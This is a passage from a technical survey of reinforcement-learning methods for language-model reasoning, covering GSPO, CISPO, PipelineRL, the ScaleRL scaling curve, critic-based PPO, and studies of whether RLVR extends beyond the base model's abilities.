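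GSPO was especially useful for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks. In one Qwen3 model with 48 layers, a single update changed about 10% of the sub-networks that processed the same response, which made the token ratios fluctuate. GRPO worked only if the team recorded which sub-networks were used before the update and reused them. GSPO didn't need this workaround, and it scored better than GRPO in mathematics and programming for the same compute.

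The noisy ratio may not be the full explanation. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared a version of GSPO with one that kept the clipping but did not use the ratio as a weight, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This is to be expected if the clipping limits are as tight as those of Zheng and colleagues, because almost every weight is then very close to 1.

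It is also odd that GSPO and CISPO both beat GRPO, since GSPO discards about a hundred times the share of tokens that GRPO does and CISPO discards none. The share of discarded tokens therefore can't be the main problem with GRPO. GSPO and CISPO are alike in that neither removes single tokens from the middle of a response it otherwise learns from.

### Faults in the software

Developers usually generate rollouts with one program and train with another. Both use the same parameters, so they should give every token the same probability, but they round numbers differently. If the generator gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the training program gave it 0.13, the ratio would be 1.3, and DAPO would treat the token's probability as having already risen too far, even though the policy had not changed.

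MiniMax found that this mismatch kept the reward from rising. The largest errors came from the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into a score for each possible token. Computing this layer with 32-bit numbers raised the correlation between the two programs' probabilities from about 0.9 to 0.99, and the reward began to rise. MiniMax did not see the problem in smaller, ordinary models, but Khatri and colleagues later got a large improvement from the same fix on one with 8 billion parameters.

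Generation also takes up most of the time. In a conventional system, all the processors write rollouts and then all of them train. Short responses finish early, leaving the processors underused until the longest ones are done. Generating enough rollouts for many updates at once keeps the processors busier, but the last of those updates then learn from an outdated policy. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, express the trade-off as

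$$\frac{\Delta R}{\Delta t} = \frac{\Delta R}{\Delta S}\times\frac{\Delta S}{\Delta t}$$

where $R$ is the reward, $S$ the number of samples and $t$ the time. Larger rounds of generation raise the second factor and eventually lower the first.

PipelineRL lets some processors generate continuously while others train. After each update, the generators pause briefly, load the new parameters and continue their unfinished responses, so the start of a long response comes from an older policy than its end. The generators also keep intermediate results computed with the old parameters. In tests, keeping these results changed the output distribution only slightly.

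On 128 Nvidia H100 processors, PipelineRL trained a 7B model to the same reward about twice as fast as a conventional system that made 32 updates per round of generation. With 64 updates, conventional training diverged. With PipelineRL, the model learned as much from each sample as in conventional training with 8 or 16 updates per round. The speedup is approximate because Piché and colleagues estimated the conventional system's speed partly from a smaller setup. They also expect less benefit with few processors, which are busy anyway, or with very many, where generating the longest response becomes the bottleneck.

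### A curve for comparing recipes

Most of these methods came with a test against one or two rivals in a single setting. Such tests can mislead, because a recipe that leads early may also level off early. Khatri and colleagues therefore spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing recipes by the curves they follow. They model the pass rate $R$ on held-out problems after $C$ GPU-hours of training as

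$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $R_0$ is the pass rate before training and $A$ is the ceiling. The policy has made half of its possible gain at $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, and the exponent $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. Both $B$ and $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ describe compute efficiency. Rearranging the formula makes $B$ easier to interpret:

$$\frac{R-R_0}{A-R} = \left(\frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{mid}}}\right)^{B}$$

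The left side is the gain so far divided by the gain still to come. When $B$ is 2, doubling the compute multiplies this ratio by 4.

As an illustration, take a recipe with $R_0=0.30$, $A=0.61$, $B=2$ and $C_{\mathrm{mid}}=2{,}000$ GPU-hours, and compare it with a faster one that has a ceiling of 0.52 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours:

| GPU-hours | Ceiling 0.61, midpoint 2,000 | Ceiling 0.52, midpoint 1,000 |
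|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.455 | 0.476 |
| 4,000 | 0.548 | 0.507 |
| 8,000 | 0.592 | 0.517 |
| 16,000 | 0.605 | 0.519 |

A developer who stopped at 2,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong recipe. Khatri and colleagues write in their conference slides: "Cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer!" Even the better recipe gains only 1.3 points from the last doubling.

To fit the curve, they held out 1,000 of 53,000 maths problems and had the policy answer each one 16 times every 100 training steps. They ignored roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the score rises quickly and less predictably. They then tried values of $A$ between 0.45 and 0.80 in steps of 0.005, along with 100 values of $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, found the best $B$ for each pair, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. In three runs of the same recipe, the fitted ceiling varied by at most 0.015 either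 way, so they treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise.

A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, worked much worse than the S-shaped curve. Fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean solving every problem. Leaving out more of the early data lowered the prediction to 0.74. The S-shaped curve predicted 0.645 both times, and the run leveled off near 0.65.

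### When a better recipe raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues first looked for improvements to a weak starting point. They trained an 8B model that had already learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning, using GRPO with DAPO's clipping limits and no KL penalty. Each update used 16 responses to each of 48 problems. They tested changes to this setup in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and extended the runs that were stable.

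Some changes raised the fitted ceiling considerably. Computing the output layer with 32-bit numbers raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. CISPO and GSPO both had clearly higher ceilings than DAPO. Ignoring prompts whose responses all got the same reward helped too, as did permanently removing prompts once the policy solved them at least 90% of the time. Three ways of normalising the advantages gave similar results.

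DAPO's ceiling also depended on its upper clipping limit, rising and then falling as the limit increased. CISPO gave almost the same results with caps of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO also tolerated small changes to its limits, but only after the team had made the limits about ten times as large as those Zheng and colleagues used. Some GSPO runs still diverged. On Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta, restarting from an earlier checkpoint did not help. This conflicts with the Qwen team's finding that GSPO solves the instability of such models.

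The ScaleRL recipe combines the best choices and contains no new algorithm. It uses the CISPO loss, the precision fix, the two rules for dropping prompts, and PipelineRL with training at most 8 updates ahead of generation. It weights the loss equally across prompts and divides advantages by their standard deviation over the whole batch. When the reasoning runs too long, the system inserts a sentence telling the model that time is up and it should give its final answer. ScaleRL's fitted ceiling was 0.61, higher than those of the team's reproductions of the GRPO, DAPO and MiniMax recipes.

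In the next experiment, Khatri and colleagues started from the complete recipe, changed one component at a time back to its original version, and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings now all fell within the margin of 0.02. Removing the precision fix, which had seemed to add 9 points, made little difference. Replacing CISPO with DAPO mainly lowered efficiency. When the team refitted all the runs with a common ceiling, $B$ was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO. If the two had the same midpoint, DAPO would need about a fifth more compute to reach 95% of the possible gain.

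The researchers attribute the discrepancy to overlap between the components. Numerical errors do the most harm to losses like DAPO's, so the precision fix helps less once CISPO is in place. They recommend keeping both, since a component that is redundant in one setting may be essential in another. On Scout, for example, the precision fix improved results even within the full recipe.

The early ceilings may also be less reliable than they look. The starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of responses hit the length limit. A ceiling fitted to such a run could reflect the start of a breakdown more than the level steadier training would have approached. The margin of 0.02 comes from repeated runs of the finished recipe, and nobody measured it for unstable runs.

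The evidence therefore supports a limited version of this view. A bad recipe can make training level off far below what the model could reach, as the first DAPO run also showed. Once a recipe is stable, further changes to the loss or the prompt selection mostly affect how quickly training reaches its ceiling. PipelineRL is a borderline case because the paper's main text credits it mainly with better efficiency, while an appendix says it also raises the ceiling.

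### Whether to bring back the critic

Like GRPO, all of ScaleRL's experiments omitted PPO's critic, which predicts the eventual reward. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI tested that choice in more than 1,200 training runs. Of these, 96 used language models and the rest used simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum.

Besides using the critic's predictions as a baseline, PPO can replace part of the later outcome with the critic's prediction from a point further along in the response, which is called *bootstrapping*. This makes the update less noisy, because the prediction does not depend on every random choice that follows. But errors in the critic then bias the update, and a larger batch reduces the noise but not the bias.

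Wei and colleagues express the trade-off in terms of the angle between the estimated gradient and the true one. For a batch of $N$ rollouts, the expected cosine of that angle is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/N}}$$

A cosine of 1 would mean a perfect direction. The constant $c$ falls as bias grows, and $\nu$ measures the noise. Larger batches bring the cosine closer to $c$ but never above it. In an invented example, PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=100$, while GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=1{,}000$. With 64 rollouts, PPO's cosine is 0.50 and GRPO's is 0.25. The two are equal at 1,500 rollouts, and at 4,096 GRPO's is higher, at 0.90 compared with 0.79 for PPO.

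In training, PPO's lead over GRPO disappeared as batches grew. On maths problems with a 3B model, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points when the batch had only 4 or 16 rollouts, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with 1,024 or more. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up when a 4B model did computer terminal tasks of up to 64 turns. PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048.

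The critic is therefore most useful when rollouts are scarce. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts per batch matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less compute. The critic also helps more on longer tasks, because a single final reward is the only feedback for more actions. On the pendulum task, GRPO overtook a critic-heavy version of PPO at a batch size of 4 when episodes lasted 5 actions, but only at 65,536 when they lasted 200.

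These results make it hard to generalise from comparisons at a single batch size, such as the near-tie between PPO and GRPO that Hou and colleagues reported in 2024. But Wei and colleagues trained every run for a fixed number of updates and fitted no scaling curves, so they did not measure which method has the higher ceiling. The terminal results come from one training run per setting. The critics also received information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer or the grading tests, which developers won't always have.

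### Larger batches, longer responses and a larger model

Khatri and colleagues found bigger changes in the ceiling when they kept the ScaleRL recipe and gave it more to work with:

| Run | Ceiling $A$ | Exponent $B$ | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard settings | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Length limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
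| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

A larger batch and a higher length limit both raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, but the policy took over four times as long to reach its midpoint. Assuming a starting pass rate of 0.30, the fitted curve for the larger batch overtakes the standard one only after nearly 40,000 GPU-hours. The larger batch would still have looked worse at 16,000 GPU-hours, the length of the runs that removed one component. For a fixed batch size, the split between prompts and responses per prompt had little effect.

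Raising the response limit in stages from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens also improved MiniMax's model, from 83.3% to 86.0% on the 2024 AIME. But wrong answers grew longer faster than right ones, so the updates that discourage bad responses fell mostly on the last part of long texts, and the model began to end its responses in gibberish. MiniMax had to rebalance the loss and stop generation whenever the text became repetitive.

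Model size had the largest effect. Scout, which uses 17B parameters per token, had a ceiling 10 points higher than the standard 8B run and passed the 8B model's best performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. In contrast, Hou and colleagues had found that larger policies gained less from RLHF, but the two studies measured different things. A higher final pass rate does not necessarily mean a larger gain, because a larger model may also start higher.

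The longest run trained the 8B model with the larger batch for 100,000 GPU-hours. It took 7,400 steps, about 3.5 times as many as ProRL, an earlier experiment in prolonged training. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and the second half followed the prediction closely. For Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000.

The forecast for the 8B model was easier than the amount of compute suggests. The second 50,000 GPU-hours raised the pass rate by only about 2 percentage points on the fitted curve, so predicting no change would have been nearly right. ScaleRL's performance still plateaus, though more predictably and at a higher level than with weaker recipes. The S-shaped formula also assumes a ceiling, unlike the straight lines in the logarithm of compute that some researchers fit instead.

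The curve also differs from pretraining scaling laws, which relate separate models of different sizes. It follows a single run with a fixed model and dataset, so it can't predict a larger model's ceiling from a smaller one's. Khatri and colleagues leave a law that could to future work. Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, describes the laws for reinforcement learning as messier than those for pretraining and more specific to each study.

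Most of their evidence is from mathematics. A run that mixed mathematics with programming produced a smooth curve for each, but they did not test agents or multi-turn conversations. They measured progress on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on outside tests usually rose too, but with small batches those scores stopped improving while the held-out pass rate was still rising.

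The outside tests also complicate the idea that falling entropy limits training. Runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 lost entropy at nearly the same rate per step, yet the larger batch did much better on those tests throughout. The variety of responses, which DAPO's higher clipping limit was meant to preserve, is evidently not enough to explain which recipe generalises better.

Khatri and colleagues used only checked rewards, so their results do not show that ScaleRL would raise the plateau of RLHF. Against a flawed reward model, a more efficient optimiser could reach the point of over-optimisation sooner. MiniMax used CISPO with learned judges on tasks that rules could not check. The judges favoured long answers, and correcting this bias before training often failed to keep it from affecting the policy. The team had to monitor the run and recalibrate the judge whenever answers grew longer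 without getting better.

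## The view that the base model sets the ceiling, and methods for problems it cannot yet solve

When Khatri and colleagues trained two models with the same recipe, the larger one had a ceiling 10 points higher. One possible reason is that the ceiling depends mostly on what a model can do before reinforcement learning begins. A policy learns from its own samples, so if only the final answer is checked, it has nothing to reinforce until it samples a correct one. On this view, reinforcement learning makes the base model's correct solutions more likely without adding new ones, and it saturates as the model comes to produce those solutions reliably.

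### Giving the base model more attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by comparing pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after RLVR, with k as high as 1,024. The trained model should keep its lead over hundreds of attempts if training taught it to solve new problems, but the base model should catch up if training only made existing solutions more likely.

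For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7B to 32B parameters. Other researchers had already trained versions of these models with GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning first. Yue and colleagues also tested programming models and a model that reasons about images. These started from models that had already been fine-tuned.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a test of quantitative problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Two models trained with stronger recipes, one of them DAPO, were also overtaken, although the initial lead over the base model was nearly 30 points.

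A model that makes many attempts at a maths problem is more likely to reach the right answer by luck. The researchers therefore read the base model's correct responses to the GSM8K problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of these 25 problems, at least one response contained sound reasoning. The crossover also appeared in programming, where a guess almost never passes the tests.

Two further checks suggested that the trained models were using solutions the base models could already produce. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues also measured the *perplexity* of the trained model's responses under the base model, which is low when the base model gives each successive token a high probability. It was about as low as for the base model's own most typical responses. This second check is weak evidence,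 because it covered only two AIME problems with 16 responses from each model. Perplexity also averages over all the tokens in a response, so it can be low even if the solution depends on one unlikely step.

To test how much the choice of algorithm matters, Yue and colleagues also trained models with PPO, GRPO, DAPO and three other algorithms, then subtracted each trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. On held-out problems from the training collection, this gap ranged only from 42.6 to 43.9 points. The similar gaps support the idea that the algorithms have a common limit. But they fit poorly with the claim that training stops helping when the base model's solutions run out, because each algorithm failed to make more than 40 points' worth of existing solutions reliable.

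In one of these runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 made this drop slightly smaller. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's also reduced it only a little, so lost variety explains only part of the drop.

By contrast, a 7B model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every value of k. The base model therefore limited what this kind of reinforcement learning found, but a teacher model can supply solutions beyond that limit.

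### The case for longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would eventually overtake the base model. A month later, *ProRL* argued that it does, and that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems its base model cannot. ProRL's training seems to have run for about 2,100 steps, judging from Khatri and colleagues' comparison with their own longest run.

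Long runs tend to fail when the policy's outputs become too uniform or the KL divergence suddenly jumps. NVIDIA added safeguards to ProRL v2, a later version that trained for more than 3,000 steps on five domains. It uses DAPO's higher clipping limit, replaces uninformative prompts as DAPO does, and periodically resets the reference model, much as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. A scheduled length penalty keeps responses short, and all rewards come from checks. NVIDIA contrasts this with ordinary runs of a few hundred steps in a single domain. Because both the length and the variety of training changed, the extra steps alone may not explain a broader range of solved problems.

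Sun, Cao and colleagues also concluded that reinforcement learning can discover something new if developers train "wisely". They studied programming problems that the starting model never solved in many attempts. The models learned to solve some of these when the reward gave partial credit, which provides a signal before the first complete solution appears.

### Why coverage can rise or fall

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both results in the same experiments. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 maths problems. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 512 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. They then measured *coverage*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

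The most common result, especially in mathematics, was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had reported. The exception was BoxNet, a task from the Reasoning Gym collection that the base models rarely solve. Training the Qwen model on mathematics raised its pass@1 on BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Gemma's pass@1024 on BoxNet also rose, though its pass@1 fell.

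Coverage depended on the training data and the base model as well as the test. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the Qwen model's training reversed the direction of the change in coverage on CodeContests, a programming test. Training on mathematics raised one model's coverage on the 2025 AIME and lowered the other's. Cheng and colleagues consider this broadly consistent with ProRL, since large gains in coverage usually occur where the base model's coverage starts low.

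To see what had changed, they compared the strategies in the Qwen model's responses before and after training. They took 16 responses to each of 240 questions and had a language model group them by the main idea used to reach the answer. Algebra and exhaustive search would count as different strategies, but the same algebra in two notations would count as one. After training, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

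Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. One programming task was to find where one pattern occurs close to another. All 16 base responses compared the positions pair by pair, while 11 of the trained model's responses used a faster binary search.

The base model may still be able to use binary search, because a strategy that a model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 responses. Another 16 responses from the base model would also include some strategies that the first 16 lacked, so only part of the 12.7% is due to training.

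Cheng and colleagues explain the results with a model in which the policy chooses a strategy from a fixed list, then carries it out. When a strategy works on a training problem, the policy becomes more likely to choose it on that problem, and also on other problems to the extent that its internal features represent them as similar. If several strategies receive equal support from training, the policy keeps the base model's preferences among them.

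Here is an invented example with two strategies, algebra and listing cases. Suppose that training favours algebra so strongly that it multiplies the odds of choosing it by 100, and that the policy always carries out a strategy correctly. Three test problems then change as follows:

| What solves the problem | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@256 before | Pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, which the base model often tries | 50% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
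| Listing cases, which it sometimes tries | 2% | 0.02% | 99% | 5% |
| Algebra, which it almost never tries | 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 92% |

The average pass@1 over the three problems rises from 17% to 33%, almost entirely because of the first problem, which contributes nothing to the change in pass@256. Coverage would fall on a test with many problems like the second and rise on one with many like the third. BoxNet resembles the third problem, since the base model rarely succeeded there.

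Coverage can therefore rise without any new strategies. The model assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it cannot rule out that reinforcement learning creates new ones. It does imply that pass@k at large k is a poor test of whether this happens, because the score is most sensitive to changes on problems that a language model solves about once in k attempts, whether or not the solutions are new.

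### When more training only sharpens

A fall in coverage can also hide real learning. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH for 20 passes, with eight rollouts per problem. Over the first five passes, accuracy improved on both the training problems and MATH-500. After that, the success rate on the training problems rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, while MATH-500 accuracy stayed near 72%.

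By the end of training, the policy got at least seven of eight rollouts right on 64.3% of the problems, up from 16.0% at the start. On two harder tests, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Because training reused one small set of problems so heavily, accuracy may have plateaued for lack of new problems rather than because it had reached the base model's limit.

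Chen, Zheng and colleagues call this *overtraining*, and argue that it starts much earlier if the aim is to solve as many different problems as possible. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, its chance of success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A small increase in $p$ improves that chance at the rate

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For $k=256$, the rate at which pass@$k$ rises with $p$ is 256 when $p$ is 0 and practically zero when $p$ is 1/8. One correct rollout out of eight therefore suggests that further training on the problem can hardly improve pass@256. That training can still concentrate the policy on the solutions it already samples most often and make other problems harder to solve.

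One success in eight is only a rough guide to $p$. A problem the policy solves 1% of the time has an 8% chance of producing a success in eight rollouts, and its pass@256 is still only 92%. But the general argument holds because most of the room for improvement is in problems with no successes at all.

The team then followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the policy later lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. Chance accounts for some of the apparent gains, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. Still, the overall decline in pass@256 shows only that losses exceeded gains, not that there were no gains.

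In another experiment, the team updated the policy only on problems for which all eight rollouts were wrong. GRPO would learn nothing from these problems because it subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves zero when every reward is the same. The team instead gave each wrong response a reward of −1 without subtracting the average, so training made all eight less likely and shifted probability towards responses the policy had not yet sampled. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both tests, whereas it fell when the team trained only on problems with many successes. A policy can therefore learn something useful from failures alone, contrary to the simplest argument that the base model sets the ceiling.

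The method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), uses this argument to weight each problem. It starts by treating every value of $p$ as equally likely, updates those probabilities after eight rollouts, and averages the rate of improvement over the values that remain plausible. The main experiments use $k = 16$, which gives a weight of 6.0 for a problem with no successes, 2.1 with one, 0.7 with two and 0.2 with three. BBG ignores problems with four or more successes. It also gives correct responses less weight than wrong ones, a technique taken from earlier work.

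GRPO's pass@256 fell below the base model's on all four maths tests, while BBG's matched or exceeded it. On three of the tests, BBG was at most 0.4 points above the base model, but on the 2025 AIME it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or from 16 problems to 19. BBG therefore mostly prevented a loss of coverage, and its single-attempt accuracy was slightly lower than GRPO's. On MATH-500, for example, BBG scored 75.6% at pass@1 and GRPO 77.5%. Stopping training early takes less compute and also keeps much of the coverage, with a similar loss of single-attempt accuracy.

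The team also found that the base model scored higher on every test when they accepted a correct answer in any marked box in the response. Some of the early improvement from RLVR therefore probably comes from better formatting, which may also help explain how models in earlier experiments gained so much from a handful of problems.

### Easy problems take most of the gain

Standard training seems to help most with problems that a model can already solve. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) divided maths problems by difficulty and found that nearly all the improvement came from the easier ones. Training on hard problems alone raised pass@128, but the model gradually forgot how to solve easier ones. Training on easy problems alone lowered pass@128. Interference between problems may be part of the cause. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that learning to solve some training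 problems made a model worse at others, and proposed concentrating training on problems the model is unlikely to solve.

This pattern does not always hold. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) trained a model to write code that describes electronic circuits, and pass rates rose most on problems that started below 20%. But 10 of the 156 test problems remained unsolved in every condition. These required reasoning about the timing of several steps or following unusual specifications, and leading models also failed to solve many of them.

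More training does not reliably help a model solve problems that the base model cannot. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) trained a model to find small objects in large, cluttered images. On hard images, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 53.8% in the first 10 steps, then fell to 50.0% by step 200. The model never earned a reward on many hard images, and giving those images more rollouts helped only a little.

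A flat score can also make a solvable problem look hopeless. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes hard problems on which the policy fails for many steps and then abruptly succeeds. Every reward before the first success is zero, so the usual measurements can't distinguish a problem that the policy is about to solve from a hopeless one.

### Making unsolved problems solvable

A model may fail to solve some problems even in hundreds of attempts, and *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls these "unsolvable" for the model. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), training on them requires outside help before the reward becomes informative. This help can be an easier version of the task, or a partial or complete solution.

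When a model earned no reward at all, Prakash and Buvanesh found that mixing easier instances of the same task into the training set worked well, without a teacher. Very easy instances alone did not help, but a mixture of all the available difficulties did, so developers do not have to search for the right level. Denser rewards and bonuses for varied responses were ineffective in the same setting. Sun and colleagues, however, found partial credit, a form of denser reward, useful. The value of partial credit therefore probably depends on whether the task has intermediate steps that a program can grade well.

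*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) used correct solutions to work out which skills a policy lacked. It took 98 maths problems that the policy had failed in every attempt and extracted an outline of the reasoning from a verified solution to each. When its prompt included help based on these outlines, the policy solved 78 of the problems at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%. The policy had thus failed many of the problems because it did not find or combine the right steps, although it could carry them out. The experiment does not show that the policy could later solve the problems without help in the prompt.

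Chen, Gao and Wu (2026) went further in *CoScale-RL* and fine-tuned the policy on several complete solutions to each problem. They classed a problem as unsolvable if the policy's accuracy on it was below 5%, solvable between 5% and 70%, and solved above 70%. For unsolvable problems they added more solutions, using existing ones first and then new ones from a stronger model, QwQ-32B. Once a problem became solvable, they trained the policy on it with GRPO and increased the number of rollouts if progress stopped.

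One reason for this division of labour is that extra rollouts are wasteful on a problem the policy almost never solves. The team estimate that a stable update could take 10,000 rollouts or more at an accuracy of 0.1%. The other reason is that several solutions to the same problem may teach something that one solution does not. In the model Cheng and colleagues propose, fine-tuning reinforces only the strategies in its demonstrations, so a single demonstration teaches a narrow way of solving a problem.

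Chen, Gao and Wu also calculate how the number of rollouts affects the gain in accuracy per rollout. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and $N$ the number of rollouts per problem. Under their assumptions, which include a small learning rate, the gain depends on the ratio $u=\eta/N$ and equals

$$u\,(b - c\,u)$$

The constant $b$ measures the benefit of the update, and $c$ measures the harm done by noise. The gain is largest when $u$ equals $b/(2c)$. The gain falls to zero at twice that value, and beyond it training makes the policy worse. If a run becomes unstable, a developer can therefore add rollouts or lower the learning rate, though overdoing either wastes computation.

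The method trains the policy on groups of problems in separate runs, so that a failure in one group does not harm the others. To merge the results, it fine-tunes the initial policy on the combined last 100 correct responses to each problem.

They tested the full method on Qwen2.5-0.5B Instruct, a very small model, using problems in combinatorics and probability. The comparison models first learned from one solution to each of 32,000 problems, about the same amount of fine-tuning data as CoScale-RL used. Average accuracy in per cent was:

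| Method | MATH-500 | AMC12 | OpenMathReasoning | OlymMATH | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 6.0 |
| One solution per problem, then GRPO | 16.7 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| One solution per problem, then ScaleRL | 19.1 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| CoScale-RL | 40.7 | 7.6 | 14.2 | 1.3 | 6.8 |

On the first four tests, which included only combinatorics and probability problems, CoScale-RL's accuracy was on average 3.76 times that of the original model. This average overstates the gain because some starting scores were close to zero. The improvement barely carried over to the general puzzles in Reasoning Gym, where plain GRPO did better.

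ScaleRL, the recipe with the highest ceiling in the experiments of Khatri and colleagues, was no better than GRPO overall. For a model this weak, the choice of recipe mattered much less than the solutions it was fine-tuned on. The gain still required reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on several solutions per problem, the model scored 23.2% on MATH-500, slightly below its starting score.

Chen, Gao and Wu tested fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on a single 2025 AIME problem that a 1.5B model had failed to solve in 4,096 attempts. After fine-tuning on 50 solutions from QwQ-32B, the model solved it in 7 of 512 attempts. GRPO with 512 rollouts per step then raised its accuracy on the problem to 80% in 50 steps.

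The model might have memorised the answer, so the researchers changed the numbers in the problem to create eight new versions. The model could already solve some of them occasionally. After another 80 steps of training on these versions, without further solutions from the teacher, its accuracy on them exceeded 80%. It had learned a method that worked for different numbers, at least within one narrow type of problem.

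These results mostly agree with the central claim of Yue and colleagues. The solutions that made the problem solvable came from a 32B-parameter model, and reinforcement learning then made them reliable. The method improves the model that reinforcement learning starts from, so it needs a teacher that can already solve the problem, either to write solutions or to score the student's own tokens. For a frontier model, such a teacher may not exist.

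### Reusing problems that the policy always solves

Developers usually drop problems that the policy now solves every time, since GRPO learns nothing from them. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, looked for ways to keep using such problems. They selected 4,300 MATH problems that the base model had solved in all eight attempts and trained Qwen3 1.7B and 4B models on those problems alone.

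The best method was to ask the policy for wrong answers. When all eight rollouts in a group were correct, it replaced two of them with rollouts from a prompt that added an instruction to write an incorrect solution. The six correct rollouts then have an advantage of about +0.6 each and the two wrong ones about −1.7, so the group provides a training signal again.

| Training | 1.7B model | 4B model |
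|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| GRPO with a higher temperature | 29.7 | 38.1 |
| GRPO with a reward model's score added | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| GRPO with deliberate wrong solutions | 31.5 | 41.2 |

Deliberate wrong solutions raised the average score across eight tests of mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following. The gain over GRPO was about 2.5 points for both models, or 9.0% for the smaller and 6.4% for the larger. The method also helped when only 40% of the training problems were saturated, raising the average from 38.0 to 39.8. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gain over GRPO was only 0.7 points.

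Creating a difference in reward was not enough by itself. When Yang and colleagues kept a correct solution and replaced only its final answer with a wrong one, both models did worse than with GRPO, probably because training discouraged sound reasoning. Adding zero rewards to the group without any actual wrong responses also made the 4B model worse. Training seems to require complete wrong responses that the policy could plausibly have produced.

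Nearly half of the 4B model's gain over GRPO came from one test, GPQA, where GRPO lowered the score from 38.9% to 31.3% and the new method raised it to 40.4%. Part of the benefit therefore came from avoiding the damage done by ordinary training on easy problems. The study reports only average accuracy, so it doesn't show whether training on such problems narrows coverage, as the overtraining argument would predict.

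In a longer run, Yang and colleagues periodically searched the remaining data for problems the policy had begun to solve every time. They had found 443 more by step 80, and accuracy on the 2025 AIME had risen from 22.1% to 32.7%. This lets a developer get more out of a fixed set of problems, but it does not help with problems the policy cannot solve at all.

### Problems that resist learning

A policy can fail to learn a problem even when some of its rollouts are correct. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, trained three small models with GRPO on maths problems. They called a problem hard if the model initially solved it in less than 10% of attempts. A hard problem was unlearnable if the policy found at least one correct solution during training but still solved it in less than 10% of attempts when accuracy on held-out problems levelled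 off.

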